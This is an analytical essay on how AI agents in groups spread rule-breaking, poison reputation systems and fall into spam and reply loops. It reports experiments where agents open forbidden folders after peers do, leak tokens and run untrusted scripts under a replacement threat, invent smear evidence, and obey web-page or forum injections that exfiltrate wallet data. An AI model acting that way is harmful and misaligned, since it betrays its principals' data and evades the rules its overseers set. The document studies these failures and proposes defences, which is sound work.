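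### Watching peers and listening to them

An experimenter can measure something close to a threshold by showing one agent different numbers of rule-breakers. Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, describes such an experiment. The agent worked on a finance team and had to write a report, but the file it needed was in a folder it had been instructed not to open. The correct response was to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read updates from ten teammates on a shared board. Only the tested agent ran on a model, and the researchers scripted the teammates' updates, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times.

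In some runs, teammates argued openly for opening the folder. In others, teammates agreed to obey the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. These teammates gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to follow them. The two series had different baselines, so each result should be compared with its own baseline.

| What the agent saw | Runs in which it opened the folder | Baseline |
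|---|---|---|
| Teammates insisted that the restriction was gone | 11% | 33% |
| Teammates argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 9% | 33% |
| A teammate asked it to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed itself | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed themselves | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed themselves | 98% | 44% |

Open persuasion backfired, but setting an example without arguing for it worked very well. Laurmaa suggests that agents recognise an argument as pressure, but when their teammates reverse course, they take it as a sign that those teammates have learned something new.

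If Laurmaa is right, the agent may have broken the rule partly because it falsely believed the rule no longer applied. In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, it never gave a teammate's example as its reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of them, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. It may have taken the reversals as confirmation of that message. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have had the folder's owner confirm that the rule still applied just before the teammates reversed themselves. An agent that had only been mistaken should then obey, while one that followed its peers would still open the folder.

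The figures also depend on the researchers' decision to adjust the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, so that it would be easy to push in either direction. In a team of eleven such agents, about five would open the folder without encouragement, and their example would probably lead most of the others to do the same. A team whose members almost never broke the rule alone might have nobody to start the process. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* notes that the researchers tested only one model in one scenario. Check Point sells software to control agents, so it has an interest in concluding that agents need outside controls.

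In a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones, which makes the use of scripted teammates less of a concern. But the follow-up shows only how a single agent responds, not how far rule-breaking would spread through a team whose members can all influence one another.

Priyanshu and colleagues simulated a forum like Moltbook for 25 days with 2,533 agents, all of which wrote their own posts. Each agent had a profile of an invented human, including details about health and money. Agents revealed private information about their human in 12.8% of replies when the previous reply in the thread had done the same, compared with 1.6% when it had not.

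This eightfold difference probably overstates how much agents follow each other's example, because some communities invited personal stories while others discussed technical tools. More than 16% of posts in the introductions forum leaked something, compared with less than 2% in some technical forums. Two neighbouring replies may both reveal private details because they answer the same personal question. It would be fairer to compare leaking and clean replies within the same thread topic.

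In a second test, Priyanshu and colleagues put single agents into frozen copies of the forum, most of which also contained planted posts that casually shared private details. Telling the agents to keep such details private cut the number of leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. A clear rule can therefore work quite well in a permissive environment, but its effect depends heavily on the model.

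Peers are not the only influence on agents in an organisation. 송 (2026), in *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개*, reports an experiment by researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere, who gave six models 3,360 tasks in 16 simulated workplaces. The bad influences were colleagues who advised skipping safety steps, memories of past exceptions, and superiors who ordered the agent to act first and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information in 16.5% of cases with none of these influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three. The published results summary doesn't separate the colleagues' effect from the others. It does suggest how a norm could outlast the agents that started it, since a stored exception can serve as a precedent after they have gone.

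### Secrets as the price of help

Open requests sometimes work. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an experiment by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping an access token secret. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but the coding agents first had to post the token and run an untrusted script to get it. In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24%. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%.

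When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while many of the leaks came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3.

It isn't clear how much of this came from a norm. The 24 agents offered something the tested agent needed, so it may have just accepted a bad trade. The published accounts also don't establish that the tested agent faced the same demands in the ordinary forum. If it didn't, the comparison mostly measures the effect of making the demands. A better control would have one stranger offer the same help on the same terms. If far fewer tested agents accepted the stranger's offer, that would be evidence that the crowd made the demand seem normal.

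Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* also reports 49 runs in which nobody mentioned the forum to the agent. The agent found and opened it in 80% of these runs and signed up in 59%. Three agents posted the token and five ran the script, but most that signed up took neither of these dangerous steps. An attacker therefore wouldn't always need to send an invitation. The percentages are rough at best, because the tests were part of an internal hackathon and the providers' content filters cut short the trials of two of the nine models.

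Open pressure reduced rule-breaking in the Check Point results but accompanied more of it in the AE Studio results. This may be because AE Studio's agents could still withhold help, whereas Check Point's teammates mostly offered arguments, and even the one that asked for a favour had already given its help. An agent that resists arguments that a rule is unimportant may still break the rule to finish its task.

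### When protective norms win

Caution can spread in the same way as rule-breaking. While Microsoft Research was attacking its own platform, one agent began to post frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general request to protect its principal's data. Another agent turned a discussion set off by the attacks into a manifesto on privacy, which became one of the top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents adopted the norm before anyone had attacked them.

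The shared language is good evidence that the manifesto influenced how agents explained their refusals, but weaker evidence that it caused the refusals, because the agents had also experienced attacks in the meantime. Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates from before and after the post, and describes only a small number of agents as security-minded. The evidence from the real Moltbook is more limited. Priyanshu and colleagues cite research in which agents there resisted risky instructions only inconsistently, and some of that resistance may have come from people, who can post through agents' accounts.

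The 24 objectors in DeepMind's experiment took stronger action than Microsoft's agents but achieved less. One audited the library, warned three peers privately, filed bug reports and stopped work until somebody restored order. Another confirmed that the cheat worked, declined to use it and posted a public warning. Several proposed technical fixes. None of this stopped the cheating. The objectors sent their complaints to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run, and they could not remove false proofs or suspend cheating agents.

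The outcomes probably differed partly because Microsoft's agents had time to discuss one attack before the next arrived, while DeepMind's had 27 minutes. Incentives probably mattered too. Microsoft's agents were doing their job when they refused to reveal their principals' data, but a DeepMind agent that refused to cheat lost the remaining problems to those that cheated. Each Microsoft agent also controlled the data it was asked for, so its refusal was enough to protect that data, whereas a DeepMind agent that held back couldn't protect the problems from the others. These are only two cases and they differed in many ways, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't rank them. Repeating DeepMind's experiment with a way to freeze disputed problems would be a good test of whether the objectors mainly lacked power.

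The more popular norm isn't reliably the better one. Voting on the platform made the manifesto prominent, but it also buried an agent that objected when others joined a smear campaign there. Agents can also promote a norm without following it. Techno-Science describes agents in Emergence's towns that ignored their own warnings.

Granovetter's model suggests that committed objectors would help most among the members who are easily swayed. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, suppose that the ten members with thresholds from 10 to 19 will never join. The first ten members still break the rule, but nobody is left to take the total from 10 to 20, so the other 80 hold back. If the ten objectors had instead been those with thresholds from 90 to 99, the other 90 members would all have joined. A company that can strengthen only some of its agents should therefore start with the most easily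 swayed, which are probably not the ones it trusts with its most important work. An attacker could still raise the total to 20 by planting ten agents that break the rule, and the other 80 would then join.

### Removing the opportunity and the reward

The most dependable defence is to make the forbidden act impossible. If the folder in Check Point's experiment had required a permission that the agent lacked, the agent could not have opened it even when eight teammates reversed themselves. AE Studio's agents could not have leaked a token they never held. But some agents need access for legitimate work, and many rules, such as "give honest proofs", are hard to turn into a permission. Technical controls can also fail, as DeepMind's grader did.

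If agents must keep the ability to break a rule, their owner can remove the reward for breaking it. DeepMind could have withheld credit until after a second check and reopened any problem whose proof turned out to be false. Honest agents would then have had less reason to give up. But checking takes time, so honest agents would also have waited longer for credit.

Laurmaa recommends an alert when several agents abandon the same restriction within a short period. This detects the spread itself, so it can work even if each message seems harmless. It will also raise false alarms when somebody really lifts a restriction, since all the agents should then change their behaviour together. The alert has to lead to action quickly, because one that a human read after an hour would have been too late in DeepMind's case. Investigators also need a record of what each agent read before it acted, because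 Check Point's agent never mentioned its teammates' example.

Paglieri and colleagues want agents to have open, monitored channels and a way to govern themselves. They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. Many successful communities let members help make the rules and use graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences. Under such a system, agents in DeepMind's experiment might have been able to flag a proof. Its author would then have lost credit for it and, after several offences, access to the library. The Indian Express quotes the paper's argument that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". The OpenAI incidents make this plausible, but they don't show that agents with an official channel would not build a second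 one.

The Next Web reports a related argument that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating, which seems only half right. The first agent would still have found the flaw, but others learned the method from the library, and those that changed their minds did so because they could see their peers succeed. A library that held back new proofs until somebody had checked them would have slowed the spread of the cheat while leaving the message board open to objectors.

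Self-government would also give attackers another target. If agents can suspend one another, a group of Sybil identities can vote to suspend an honest agent. Microsoft's smear campaign worked because agents acted on a warning about suspicious behaviour. Sanctions should therefore depend on evidence that others can check, such as a proof that fails a second test, not on the number of accusers.

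## Reputation poisoning

A reputation system turns reports about past behaviour into a score that others use to decide whom to deal with. In a marketplace for translation agents, the score might be the average of an agent's ratings out of 100, and buyers' agents might hire only translators that score at least 90. Someone who falsifies the ratings can then steer the buyers without contacting them. These attacks are population-level because they work through reports from other agents, or from accounts posing as other agents.

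### Ways to make a score mislead

The simplest attacks are praising a friend and smearing a rival. When groups do this, the attacks are usually called ballot-stuffing and bad-mouthing (Buhnova, 2022, *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything*). Suppose buyers require an average rating of at least 90. The owner of a translation agent with 100 ratings that average 85 needs 50 fake ratings of 100 to reach that threshold. A rival with 100 ratings that average 99 falls below it after only 11 fake ratings of zero. Smearing can therefore take far fewer fake ratings than inflating when buyers demand a score near the top of the scale.

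An agent with a bad score can also leave and register again under a new name, which Buhnova calls whitewashing. This requires no false reports, because the true ones stay attached to the old name.

*A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) describes a "value imbalance" attack, in which a seller builds a good reputation through honest small deals and then cheats in a large one. Suppose a translator completes 49 jobs for $2 each, takes $5,000 in advance to translate a book, and delivers nothing. 98% of its deals still count as good. If the marketplace weighted deals by their value, as Gaur and Sharma recommend, the share would fall to about 2%. But that would warn only later buyers. To protect the book's publisher, the marketplace would have had to show beforehand that the translator's reputation came from $98 of work.

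This attack exploits a rule that treats a $2 job as evidence about a $5,000 one. Strictly speaking, it doesn't poison the record, since all 49 good ratings were true. A marketplace that checked whether each rating was genuine could catch fake praise and smears, but it would have approved all of this translator's ratings.

### What a ring gains by rating itself

Some systems weight each rating by the score of whoever gave it, so that praise from an unknown account counts for little. The best-known is EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks. It calculates scores from the equation

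t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t is the list of all members' trust scores, which add up to 1. C is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the share of member i's trust that goes to member j, based on how far i's good experiences with j outnumber the bad ones. Each row adds up to 1. The superscript T swaps the table's rows and columns, so that Cᵀt adds up the trust each member receives, weighting each rater's opinion by that rater's own score. The list p divides a total of 1 among members the designers trust in advance. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the result comes from p instead of from ratings. Because t appears on both sides, a program starts with a guess and reapplies the equation until the scores stop changing.

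Now suppose some members form a ring to raise one another's scores, and none of them is pre-trusted. Let T be the ring's total trust and x the trust that outsiders give it. If a is 0.15 and the ring's members rate only one another, all the trust they hold flows back to them, and

T = 0.85(x + T)

so T is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, times x. If they had passed all their trust to outsiders, T would be only 0.85 times x. For example, if every honest member gives 5% of its trust to the ring, a ring that rates only itself ends up with 22% of all the trust in the system, while one that passes its trust on has 4%.

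The number of accounts in the ring doesn't appear in this calculation, so adding Sybil identities doesn't raise the ring's total. This protection depends entirely on the pre-trusted members. If the designers don't know whom to trust and divide p equally among all accounts, the ring's total becomes 5.7x plus the fraction of accounts it controls. An attacker with 900 of the 1,000 accounts would then hold 90% of the trust even if no outsider had rated any of them well.

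The designers could weaken rings by raising *a*. At *a* = 0.5, a ring whose members rate only each other holds no more trust than outsiders give it. But half of all trust would then come directly from the designers' choices, and an honest newcomer's good work would count for less.

EigenTrust also makes smears harder, because it treats a negative opinion as zero. A hostile account can withhold its own trust from a rival but can't subtract trust that others have given. To do more damage, the attacker has to persuade honest members to change their opinions.

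### Why equal treatment fails

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and ignores who the members are. A plain average is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust when it assigns every member the same trust in advance.

The proof assumes that an attacker can create unlimited names and any ratings it likes among them. It covers a single snapshot of the ratings and excludes functions that give everyone the same score. Suppose the most trusted agent in a network has a score of 95 and the attacker has 20. The attacker copies the whole network, creating a fake account for every member and a fake rating for every real rating. The copy of the top agent has the same position among the fake accounts as the real one has among the honest members. A symmetric function must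 therefore give both the same score, so the attacker owns an account as trusted as any in the network.

The result means that a cleverer formula alone can't solve the problem. Designers have to treat some members differently, for instance by measuring trust outwards from a known honest agent. Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules of this kind resist Sybil identities. Even without such a rule, an attack can still be unprofitable, because real accounts and ratings take money or effort to create.

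### The price of cheap names

Letting people change names easily also hurts honest newcomers. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled strangers who meet in random pairs, where each can cooperate or cheat and anyone can take a new name at any time. If people treated newcomers as well as established members, a cheat could change its name after every deal and never suffer for it. So newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement leads to substantially more cooperation as long as anyone can change names freely.

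Suppose a translator makes a $10 profit on each honest job and could gain $40 by cheating once. To make it unprofitable to cheat and start again under a new name, newcomers must forgo at least $40, for example by doing their first four jobs at cost. If one newcomer in a hundred would otherwise cheat, the 99 honest ones together forgo $3,960 to deter that one. The amount forgone must also rise with how much an established seller could steal, so markets with large deals are the hardest to enter.

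Designers sometimes start newcomers at the lowest possible score so that no agent can gain by rejoining under a new name. Gaur and Sharma do this, but under their rules buyers never return to a known cheat and occasionally try a new seller, so a cheat would still benefit from a new name. Removing that benefit would require buyers to avoid newcomers altogether, and then no newcomer could build a record.

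Friedman and Resnick also considered certified names that a person can obtain only once. These would spare newcomers the dues, but an authority would have to issue them. Douceur argued that preventing Sybil identities also requires such an authority.

### A smear campaign among agents

Testers at Microsoft Research staged a smear on the internal platform described earlier without posting anything themselves. They manipulated one agent into falsely claiming on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few other agents to vote for the post and add comments with invented support.

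The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The manipulated agent wrote 108 of them. Other agents made up evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The manipulated agent's principal had neither written nor approved the accusation, and nothing in the thread connected the accusation to the attacker.

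The invented evidence makes this worse than a repeated rumour. An agent that read the thread late would have seen what looked like several witnesses with different observations, so a rule that discounts copies of one claim would have caught only part of the problem. The attacker also risked none of its own reputation, because it used the standing of an agent that others already knew. EigenTrust would have given that agent more weight than a new account.

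The harm to the accused is less clear. An agent could lose access to tools through downvotes, but in this thread the votes went to the agents that wrote the posts and comments. The campaign may therefore have raised the accuser's score, lowered the dissenter's, and hurt the accused mainly in other agents' opinion. Microsoft Research doesn't report whether agents later refused to deal with the accused, or how many agents would have joined in without the nudges. A second run with only the original post would have measured how much the planted support added.

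### Ratings in a live registry

Measurements outside the laboratory come mainly from Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for listing and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It went live on 29 January 2026 and is meant to let agents from different organisations find and trust one another. Anyone with a wallet, an account on the ledger, can rate an agent for a small transaction fee without proving that they have used it. Owners and operators can't rate their own agents, but they can get around this by opening another wallet.

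RNWY's *What Is an ERC-8004 Sybil Attack?* reports that by February 2026 one agent had 1,511 ratings averaging 100 out of 100, all from wallets with no earlier transactions. It also puts the average across all agents between 98.5 and 99.4. RNWY offers its own trust scores for these agents, so it benefits if people distrust the raw ratings.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) later examined the same registries independently in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collecting all ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They traced each reviewer's wallet to whoever first funded it and flagged groups of reviewers whose wallets shared a source.

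| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
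| Ratings with no stated payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

These figures support RNWY's claim that suspicious ratings are common, but not its description of scores as nearly perfect everywhere. Most ratings on BNB Smart Chain, which RNWY's figures did not cover, were between 70 and 80, and many on Base were close to zero.

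The flags are not conclusive evidence of manipulation. A cryptocurrency exchange may be the first to send money to thousands of customers, so wallets with the same first funder can belong to unrelated people. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, as sources of money, but they describe no similar exclusion for exchanges. Even if one company does control many wallets, its ratings may be honest, for instance if they come from automated tests of whether agents respond. The flagged ratings also didn't always raise agents' scores. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones typically lowered scores by 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

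Individual cases are more convincing. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents. 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Independent customers are unlikely to behave this way. Since the flags exclude money from contracts, they may well have missed this group, so the method can undercount as well as overcount.

Faking a record is cheap. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. At the median price on Base, an attacker could copy every rating there, as in Cheng and Friedman's proof, for about $330 plus the cost of registering the fake agents. An attacker could also spend much less, because the contract accepts ratings far outside the usual scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of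 about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

That attack works only on buyers who rely on the plain average of all ratings. The standard warns against this, and buyers, or services that advise them, are supposed to choose which reviewers to count. But Xiong and colleagues find that the services meant to assess reviewers don't exist yet. False ratings also tend to stay, because only the reviewer can revoke a rating and an attacker has no reason to do so. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) records no revocations among 980 ratings.

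Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether false ratings had cost anyone money, but the sums agents received were small. Among Base agents to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median had received 70 cents. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. OB-David found in a forum post, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no recorded client by 9 June 2026 and that agents rarely rated one another. A reply pointed out that the ledger does not record dealings that take place outside it. We therefore have good evidence that people can fake these records and that some do, but almost none about how often AI agents act on them.

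### Making a good name harder to fake

One remedy is to accept ratings only from customers who paid. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof of payment but doesn't require anyone to check it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment that the system can verify. This would stop reviewers from inventing purchases, but a seller could still send $100 from one of its wallets to another and rate its own service, losing only the transaction fee.

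A marketplace can discourage cheating by requiring each seller to pay a stake, a deposit it loses if buyers prove that it cheated. If a seller could gain $40 by cheating and the marketplace catches half of all cheats, the deposit has to be at least $80. An honest seller gets this money back, so at 5% annual interest the deposit costs it $4 a year, much less than the four unpaid jobs in the earlier example. But a newcomer without $80 to spare can't enter. Deposits also make smears more damaging, since the victim can lose its deposit as well as its reputation if the attacker convinces the judges. Reviewers could pay deposits too, but some honest customers would then keep quiet rather than risk losing a dispute with a seller.

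A marketplace can also reward diversity among an agent's customers. Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer on Base that had rated the same agent up to 1,181 times. A limit of one rating per customer would count these as a single rating. They also recommend using the median, because one extreme rating can't move it far and an attacker needs about half of the ratings to control it. This protects an agent with a thousand ratings well, but gives little protection to the average rated agent on Ethereum, which had two. Sybil identities can also pose as different customers, so Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of each source of money instead of each wallet. This would penalise honest customers who use the same exchange. A newcomer that does excellent work for one large client would also look much like a seller that rates itself.

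RNWY recommends checking the age of reviewers' wallets, because an attacker can't quickly produce two years of history. This exposes wallets newly created for one campaign. But an attacker can age a thousand wallets in the same time as one. The attacker may also be able to buy old accounts. Ag identities under ERC-8004 are transferable, so a dishonest buyer might acquire an agent along with its good record. Honest newcomers have to wait for their wallets to age too, however good their work is.

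Personalised trust replaces a single shared score with each agent's own trust in others. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a system in which each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A buyer can pay a stranger only if a chain of such trust connects them and has enough unused capacity for the payment. The system reserves that capacity while the deal is open. Good or neutral feedback from the buyer releases it, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

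Suppose two honest agents each trust an attacker with $10. The attacker can create thousands of accounts that trust one another with $1,000 each, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through one of the two $10 links. Honest buyers can therefore have no more than $20 at risk at any time. This also limits the value imbalance attack, because an attacker who completed 49 jobs at $2 still couldn't collect $5,000 in advance from a stranger. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, though the payments were simulated.

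An attacker could pose as a buyer and give bad feedback to use up the trust between honest agents. It must first pay honest sellers and rate them well, because only this links it to them. Zhang and colleagues also limit the length of the chains. With a limit of five links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest sellers can destroy at most $4 of trust between honest agents, though a determined attacker could still afford some sabotage.

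The guarantee depends on founding members that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest, much as EigenTrust depends on its pre-trusted members. A new seller has no links, so it pays a fee to receive its first trust from one of these founders. Authorising a common payment also costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's prices, which is a lot in a market where the median paid agent had received 70 cents in total. The system therefore suits larger deals better. For small ones, it may be cheaper to let buyers try newcomers and accept an occasional loss.

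### When the bad reviews are true

Coordinated complaints aren't always poisoning. Suppose a translation agent overcharged 30 customers, who find one another on a forum and agree to post their complaints on the same day. The agent's score would fall sharply, and a detector that looks for sudden waves of similar ratings would flag the complaints. But each customer is reporting something that happened to it, so the record becomes more accurate. The customers may even need to coordinate if each fears that the seller would retaliate against a lone critic.

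It would become poisoning if each customer posted several reviews from different accounts, or if agents that had never hired the translator posed as customers and made the same complaint. The complaint would still be true, but the reviews would exaggerate how many customers had it. Similarly, the agents that invented evidence for the accusation in Microsoft's test would have corrupted the record even if the accusation had been correct.

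The case is harder when every review is true but somebody has selected the reviewers. Suppose the translator did 1,000 jobs and 20 customers were unhappy. Normally, one customer in ten leaves a review, so we would expect 98 good reviews and two bad ones. If a competitor then persuades the other 18 unhappy customers to post, the share of good reviews falls from 98% to 83%, although the translator satisfied 98% of its customers.

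The score now misleads anyone who reads it as the share of satisfied customers, even though no individual review is false. If the competitor secretly paid for the reviews, the reviews also mislead readers about why the customers wrote them. But the much more familiar practice of asking only happy customers for a review also biases the score by changing which customers write reviews, so it would be inconsistent to call one poisoning and accept the other.

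Deleting the 18 reviews would silence customers with real complaints and encourage sellers to report any criticism as an attack. The marketplace could instead ask a random sample of all paying customers for a rating and calculate the score from their answers. The competitor could still publicise the complaints and the translator its happy customers, but neither could choose who was in the sample. This works only if most of the sampled customers answer and the marketplace can tell real customers from accounts that the seller controls. It also does little for a newcomer with five customers, because one unhappy customer can decide whether anyone hires it again.

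## Reciprocal spam and attention arbitrage

Sending a message costs an agent almost nothing, but each recipient's principal pays for a model to read it. In reciprocal spam, agents keep worthless traffic going by answering, rating or promoting one another. In attention arbitrage, someone profits from the gap between the cost of reaching agents and the value of being chosen by them.

A principal can cap what its agent spends on reading, but then junk crowds out useful messages. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 junk messages and ten useful ones a day, and its cap lets it open 100, which it picks at random. On average, it will read only about one of the useful ones.

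### How replies multiply

Mathematicians call this kind of growth a branching process. Let R be the average number of further messages that each message causes. The first message causes R replies on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1 and stays constant, the expected total, including the first message, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

which is two messages at R = 0.5, ten at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99.

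When R is 1 or more, the sum has no upper bound. Some exchanges still end by chance, but only a limit stops them reliably. If the number of replies to each message follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.1, about 82% of exchanges end and the other 18% never do. A tester who ran five trials would have a 38% chance of seeing all five end, and might wrongly conclude that the agents always stop.

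R depends on the size of the group as well as on its members. Suppose each message on a forum reaches 20 agents, and each agent answers 4% of the messages it reads. R is then 0.8, and one message leads to a total of five on average, including itself. If the audience grows to 25 agents with the same reply rate, R rises to 1. The original agents have not changed, and a tester who examined one alone would see only that it seldom replies.

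This sensitivity also helps defenders. At R = 0.95, one message leads to a total of 20. If every agent became a tenth less likely to reply, R would fall to 0.855 and the total to about seven.

### Loops between agents

Microsoft Research caused a loop on its internal platform with a single message. The testers sent one agent instructions for a supposed relay game, in which each player had to look up its principal's private wallet data, send the data back and pass the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message returned to the first agent after six steps and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

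Each agent forwarded the message to exactly one other, so R was 1, with no random variation. The traffic didn't grow, but nothing in the game would have ended it. If each agent had forwarded the message to two others, the tenth step alone would have produced 1,024 messages. The relay used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' principals. At two cents a call, the bill would be little more than $2. The theft of private data was far more serious, and perhaps the loss of the agents' action budgets was too, since it may have kept them from doing other work.

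*Agents of Chaos*, the account of a live exercise mentioned earlier, includes both a false alarm and a real loop. In the false alarm, two agents kept answering each other until their owner panicked and shut one down. A person turned out to have been prompting them every few messages to write more. The agents might well have stopped without that prompting, so the exchange was not evidence of a loop.

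The researchers then tried to cause one deliberately. Someone who owned neither agent told both agents, which ran on Kimi K2.5, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This in effect set R to 1, because every message led to another. The agents continued for about an hour, then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. By then they had designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for but somebody might find useful, so it is hard to say how much of the traffic was worthless.

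A single agent can also get stuck in a loop. In another attempt, one of the two agents mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and spent about six minutes trying to work out who the other was. Another agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering the same emails because nobody had specified when to stop. Its owner eventually fixed this by restricting it to unread emails, but that would not stop two such agents from answering each other, because every new reply arrives unread.

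These cases involve few agents, but *Agents of Chaos* also cites Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks. The problem is therefore not limited to one piece of software.

### A loop of delegation

Agents can also hand a task back and forth. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) measured how often an attacker could cause this using only web pages. The target was a team of agents that shared work such as shopping, research and file handling. The shopping agent followed a link to an attacker's review site, which asked for its role and required it to involve a second agent. The research agent then visited another of the attacker's sites, which told it to return a task to the shopping agent.

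The team ran on CrewAI, a framework that treats each delegation as a question awaiting an answer. When the shopping agent started a new delegation while its first was still open, the run crashed. The table shows how often this happened in 12 trials of each combination.

| Model | Standard instructions | Added security instructions | Added planning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% | 100% |
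| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The security instructions, which told agents to ignore directions from outside web pages, protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely. For each GPT model, they prevented only two crashes in 12 trials, which could be chance. The planning step, which made agents think through a task before starting it, didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the second site and warned the user in 92% of runs. But without the security instructions, it always gave the first site its role, which a subtler attack might have exploited.

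The attack ends in a crash after one delegation loop, so the victim loses the task but doesn't face a bill that keeps growing. In a framework that handled the second delegation correctly, the agents might keep delegating in a loop until their budget ran out, or they might complete the fake errand and continue. Malla and Siby counted only the crash as a success, and by definition it can't happen to an agent that has no other agent to delegate to.

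### Floods on Moltbook

10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents a much larger burst of posts on Moltbook. On 31 January 2026, two accounts with similar names made 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. This was about 3% of all posts in the 17-day dataset. One operator probably ran both accounts with a script.

The Moltbook posts were deliberate flooding that needed no replies, so blocking the two accounts would have stopped them. Blocking Microsoft's testers after their first message would have changed nothing, because a reply loop can continue after whoever started it has gone.

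The operator tried to involve other agents. Most of the posts offered "Karma for Karma", karma being the site's measure of approval. The other 1,884 contained imitation system instructions and fake commands to upvote and follow. If agents obeyed, their votes would make the posts more visible to others. An agreement to exchange votes could also be a form of collusion. 10a Labs did not measure whether any agent complied.

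Other studies found spam across the site. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (DeMarzo and Garcia, 2026) identifies 33,578 flooded posts, which made up 0.8% of all posts but carried about ten million comments, roughly half of those stored. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports spam flags on 10.0% of 1.3 million posts but 1.1% of 6.7 million comments. Neither figure should be treated as the site's spam rate, because the studies used different data and methods. DeMarzo and Garcia, for example, excluded whole threads, including any genuine comments in them.

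Repetition alone doesn't reveal its cause. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) finds that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16.1%. Some repeated phrases came from models stuck repeating themselves, while others were templated spam, such as a request for cryptocurrency that appeared about 43,500 times. DeMarzo and Garcia looked for threads with little unique text and few authors. A script would produce such a thread, but so would two polite agents thanking each other a thousand times. To tell them apart, an investigator could check whether the messages respond to one another, or block one account and see whether the other stops.

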